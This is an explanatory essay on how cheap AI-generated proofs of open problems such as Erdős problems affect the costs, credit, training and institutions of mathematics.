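Anyone with $300 can now try an AI agent on an open problem, but AI companies are better placed to search whole collections of problems repeatedly, because they have the most computing power and the strongest models. As proofs get cheaper, related work should become more valuable, especially choosing questions and explaining answers. So far, hobbyists have solved Erdős problems with public models, and at least one leading expert has stopped trying to solve them. Most claims about the future of the profession remain untested.

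### Who can afford to search

If 20 mathematicians in a department each made one $300 attempt a month, the department would spend $72,000 a year, about half the cost of employing one more mathematician. Attempting 650 problems would cost $195,000 and would need a research grant.

Small budgets are also riskier. At a solve rate of 2.5 percent, someone who tries ten problems at random spends $3,000 and has a 78 percent chance of solving none of them. A company that tries thousands can be almost certain to solve some. An individual can improve the odds by knowing a field well enough to pick promising problems.

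Early in 2026, outsiders could solve Erdős problems without much money. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Bloom was surprised that most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models. Two of them were Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate. In January they used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve #728, a question about divisibility. Price's method is to ask a chatbot for a solution, have a fresh copy of the chatbot check it, and repeat until the result looks workable. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes a later success in which Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement.

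The strongest models are harder to get. OpenAI's internal model solved more than 100 open problems while nobody outside the company could buy access to it. A 50 percent academic discount would cut the cost of the sweep to $97,500, but it wouldn't give academics access to a model like that.

Public computing could narrow the gap. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) calls on governments to pay for computing clusters and on research funders to support laboratories financially independent of industry. In September, Dimitris Koukoulopoulos of the Université de Montréal argued on Tao's blog for a publicly funded "CERN" for AI-assisted science, citing Canada's commitment to national computing and the EU's AI Gigafactories.

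But a public cluster can't run a model that its developer keeps private. Without the best models, mathematicians might make many attempts but find few proofs, since the smaller Gemini models solved none of DeepMind's nine statements. The same problem limits the usefulness of the working group's advice that individuals consider whether a small or non-proprietary system would be enough.

### What mathematicians already do differently

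Noga Alon of Princeton has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, but he told Quanta Magazine that there is no point in trying any more now that AI can solve them. He expects many good mathematicians to use AI, and notes that several first-rate ones have left universities for AI companies.

Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and does mathematics in his spare time, has had the opposite experience. He takes ideas from a language model, then simplifies and generalizes them until the proof is easier to read than the original. He says AI has made him more productive, and strangers now ask him to collaborate. He compares mathematics to playing the piano, which people do for pleasure even if a machine could play better.

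Cheap proofs have also produced more papers that nobody reads. Bloom sees more and more 100- to 200-page papers in which AI wrote the proof, checked it and drafted the text. In a Korean news report (Jeong 2026, *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*), Sang-il Oum of the Institute for Basic Science describes a similar rise in papers by people who don't understand the mathematics they are submitting.

These are accounts from a few people, so they can't show how common each change is.

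### Why the work around a proof should gain value

Economists call two goods complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When printers get cheaper, people buy more printers and more ink. The complements of a proof include a good question, an accurate formal statement, a library of earlier results, a review and an explanation.

Suppose a mathematician takes 40 hours (an invented figure) to check and explain each new proof. At $67.50 an hour, that costs $2,700. The table shows how far a $100,000 budget would go as the cost of finding a proof falls.

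| Cost of finding each proof | Finished results | Hours of checking and explaining | Share of budget spent on those hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (estimate for a mathematician) | 1.9 | 76 | 5% |
| $10,000 (GPT-6 Astra on hard Erdős problems, failures included) | 7.9 | 315 | 21% |
| $300 (a successful run only) | 33 | 1,333 | 90% |

For the same budget, the work in the last row takes people more than 17 times as long as the work in the first. A funder who pays for a sweep should therefore also pay people to check and explain the results. If the $195,000 sweep produced 16 solutions, this would take 640 hours and cost another $43,200.

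Tao has compared finding, verifying and "digesting" a proof to gathering food, cleaning it and cooking it. *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs* quotes his prediction that mathematicians will stop treating a raw proof as a solution, just as people don't consider raw ingredients a meal. Collas goes further in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), calling theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its real product.

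The complements argument weakens if AI can also do the checking and explaining, because those jobs then get cheaper too. Gemini already wrote the formal statements for DeepMind's integer sequence conjectures, and models can draft explanations. Reading is harder to automate, because a mathematician still has to spend time on an argument to understand it.

Someone also has to want the extra theorems, or nobody will pay to have them explained. Even valuable work may go unpaid. For example, journals generally don't pay referees, and anyone can use Lean's library for free.

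Cheap proofs could also move the bottleneck in mathematics from testing conjectures to understanding proofs. Mathematicians test a conjecture by trying to prove or disprove it, and AI has made that stage cheaper. The backlog of untested conjectures could therefore shrink while proofs that nobody has understood accumulate.

### AI as a partner

Tsoukalas and colleagues believe the future of mathematics is a partnership in which AI tools expand what a mathematician can try. Their best evidence is their work with researchers, where the agent did more than answer questions that were already fully formulated.

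One project concerned an algorithm for problems in which one side tries to minimize a quantity and the other tries to maximize it. The team left both the algorithm's schedule of settings and the proof for the agent to fill in. The agent found a new schedule and proved that with it, the algorithm's error after t steps is at most proportional to 1/t, a stronger guarantee than the previous one. Other researchers have since extended the result.

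Another project concerned the graph reconstruction conjecture, the claim that you can identify any network of at least three points from all the smaller networks you can get by deleting one point. An older DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, helped the team formulate two variants of the conjecture and a possible reconstruction algorithm. AlphaProof Nexus proved one of the variants. It didn't prove that the algorithm works, but its unfinished drafts led the team to simpler versions of the conjectures.

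Timothy Nguyen, another Google DeepMind researcher, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas about what counts as understanding have always changed. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, too many for any one person to absorb fully. Nguyen expects AI to change these ideas again, with groups of mathematicians working together to interpret what it produces.

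The examples show that the partnership can work, even when the agent fails to find a proof. It's unclear how often it works, because DeepMind's team chose which projects to describe and didn't compare them with similar projects done without the agent.

### Choosing questions

Daniel Litt sees research mainly as a search for the simplest things that mathematicians don't yet understand, and considers solving problems less central. Adamczewski and Bloom cite him to support their own view that finding the right question is the harder part of much mathematical research. Solving all 68 of their conjectures would not show that a model could produce a conjecture worth including.

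Their test accepts only a proof or a disproof, so it also gives no credit for another kind of answer that mathematicians value. If someone showed that an obscure conjecture, if true, would settle a famous open problem such as the Collatz conjecture, mathematicians would often treat that as the definitive result on the obscure conjecture, because it explains why nobody has been able to prove it.

If Litt is right, cheap proofs make a mathematician with good questions more productive. One person could test 20 possible lemmas for $6,000, at $300 each, and spend the time saved deciding which ones matter. But people may not always choose the questions. AlphaEvolve has already helped formulate conjectures, although people decided which ones to pursue.

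Good questions could also run out. Willison quotes a September post in which Tao writes that AI is mining fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Tao adds that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas secret, which would damage a centuries-old tradition of openness.

However, a solved problem can lead to new work. After OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, mathematicians improved on the result within weeks. Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about how slowly the sums and products of a set of real numbers can grow. The supply of problems will therefore depend partly on whether people have time to find the next questions before AI moves on.

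### Training and motivation

Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题*, a Chinese news article, that the commentary *Science* published alongside DeepMind's paper declared that the era of AI for research-level mathematics had arrived. Zhang also reports that some mathematicians fear large-scale use of AI will weaken people's motivation to explore problems and understand proofs. DeepMind's team answers that even failed attempts can give people new ideas.

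*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration by 25 Fields medalists, makes a broader case against the race to solve problems. Tao, one of the 25, published it on his blog in September, and more than 7,000 people signed it within a week. The medalists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, as quoted in KIberblick's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (2026). Famous problems used to be landmarks because solving one usually required a new idea, which others then discussed and simplified until students could learn it. If companies compete on the number of problems solved, they may collect the answers without developing the ideas.

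The medalists call students and ideas the profession's most precious resources, according to Yicai's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). A supervisor gives a student a problem largely to develop the student's research abilities. Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, told Jeong that students need to struggle through exercises but now have a very tempting way to avoid the struggle. A model readily gives them one answer, so they may never look for other ways to solve the problem.

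Cheap proofs threaten research problems for beginners more than they threaten exercises, because a student can learn from a problem that someone else has already solved, but a doctorate normally requires an original result. *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, May 2026) describes how the model produced a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from Gowers. A supervisor could spend $300 to check whether AI can solve a problem before assigning it, but if the attempt succeeded, the problem would no longer be open.

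Oum worries that sweeping through a large number of problems at once and solving a few of them could cut off the field's new shoots and leave a wasteland. A sweep is most likely to solve the easier open problems, which are also the most suitable for beginners.

There is little evidence yet on how using AI affects students. AI discouraged Alon, an expert, from working on particular problems, but it encouraged van Doorn, an amateur. Universities would have to follow students for several years to learn whether those who use AI become weaker researchers.

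### Are Erdős problems a guide to the rest of mathematics?

Erdős problems are a convenient test for AI, but not a representative sample of mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine, most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have been more accessible to language models than other areas. They also range from very easy to very hard, so even a mediocre system can solve some. Bloom has criticized their use as a benchmark, partly because people have put far more effort into some than others.

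Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, noted in August that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved were solved with counterexamples. The logical form of a problem can't fully explain this, because mathematicians can restate many theorems as claims that something exists. Gowers tentatively suggests that language models can draw on a lot of mathematics and work very fast, so they do best when a solver can try many fairly standard ideas until one works. People may be better at studying a problem deeply until they find a surprising concept. Experts were often amazed by an AI solution at first, then decided that a suitable specialist could have found it with one small hint.

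If that is right, paying for ten times as many tries would help mainly with problems that a lucky combination of known ideas can solve, and much less with problems that need a new concept.

Gowers expected the post to become outdated quickly, and part of it has, since the later results Binder counted don't show any special strength in counterexamples. Prices are still less certain for most of mathematics, because the most complete cost records are for Erdős problems and integer sequences.

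Predictions about mathematicians' jobs depend heavily on how far AI's abilities extend. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and announced a move to OpenAI's safety team, expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" very soon at what professional mathematicians do now (in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay published in August, argues that AI models are nowhere near as capable as experienced academics. That claim became much harder to defend in November, when Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. But mathematicians also teach, explain and choose questions, so even superhuman proving wouldn't by itself settle whether universities will still employ them for that work.

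### Credit and prizes

It is unclear who deserves credit when someone pays $300 for an agent to solve an open problem. The Leiden working group says that only people should hold credit and responsibility. It also says they should disclose the tools they used and try to find the earlier work behind the result.

Conventions for crediting AI-assisted proofs vary. The paper on the unit distance problem lists "OpenAI" as its author. Van Doorn says AI deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers. Price, Tao and others co-wrote a paper solving Erdős problem #1196, though Price doesn't claim to know enough mathematics to verify the solutions that models produce.

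If Tao is right that raw proofs will stop counting as solutions, more of the credit will go to whoever explains the result. That would fit the complements argument, but it would also remove one of the rewards of research. *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs* quotes Gowers's prediction that the era of having your name forever attached to a theorem is ending.

Priority disputes are already happening. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, for a fluid pushed by an outside force, 12 hours after Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced results on closely related problems. Both groups had built on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and mathematicians dispute who deserves the credit.

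Erdős's cash prizes offer little financial reason to run an agent. They ranged from $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars, and a nonprofit foundation has promised to keep paying them. A $300 attempt at a problem with a $1,000 prize would need a 30 percent chance of success to break even. At Astra's 3 percent solve rate on hard Erdős problems, the prize would have to be about $10,000 to cover that $300.

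### What institutions have decided

Most of the new policy consists of recommendations. The International Mathematical Union, which awards the Fields Medal, has endorsed the Leiden Declaration, and more than 3,000 people had signed it by July. The declaration doesn't bind journals, universities or funders. Its recommendations for them include:

- **Publication.** Mathematicians should continue to publish results in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books. Press releases and blog posts can support these but not replace them.
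- **Standards of proof.** Societies might require authors to describe the main arguments of an AI proof in human terms, and to supply a formal proof where appropriate.
- **Partnerships with companies.** Funders should consider whether a joint project fits the declaration's values, and universities should give researchers legal help in negotiating with companies.

The working group also warns that universities and funders may start to reward using AI for its own sake. They might then favor questions that AI can answer over more important ones, and put researchers without access to AI at a disadvantage.

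Mathematicians don't all agree on the response. Gowers attended the workshop that led to the declaration but didn't sign it, though he says in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that this was less because of any concrete disagreement than for other reasons. A Fields medalist himself, he didn't sign the medalists' declaration either.

The working group's most useful recommendation for judging costs is that every paper include a section disclosing the tools and computing used. The group says many journals, publishers and societies already have guidelines for such disclosure, but it leaves the exact form open. If authors reported only the successful run, readers would again see a price of a few hundred dollars. Funders could ask for the number of problems tried and the total spent, including on failures.
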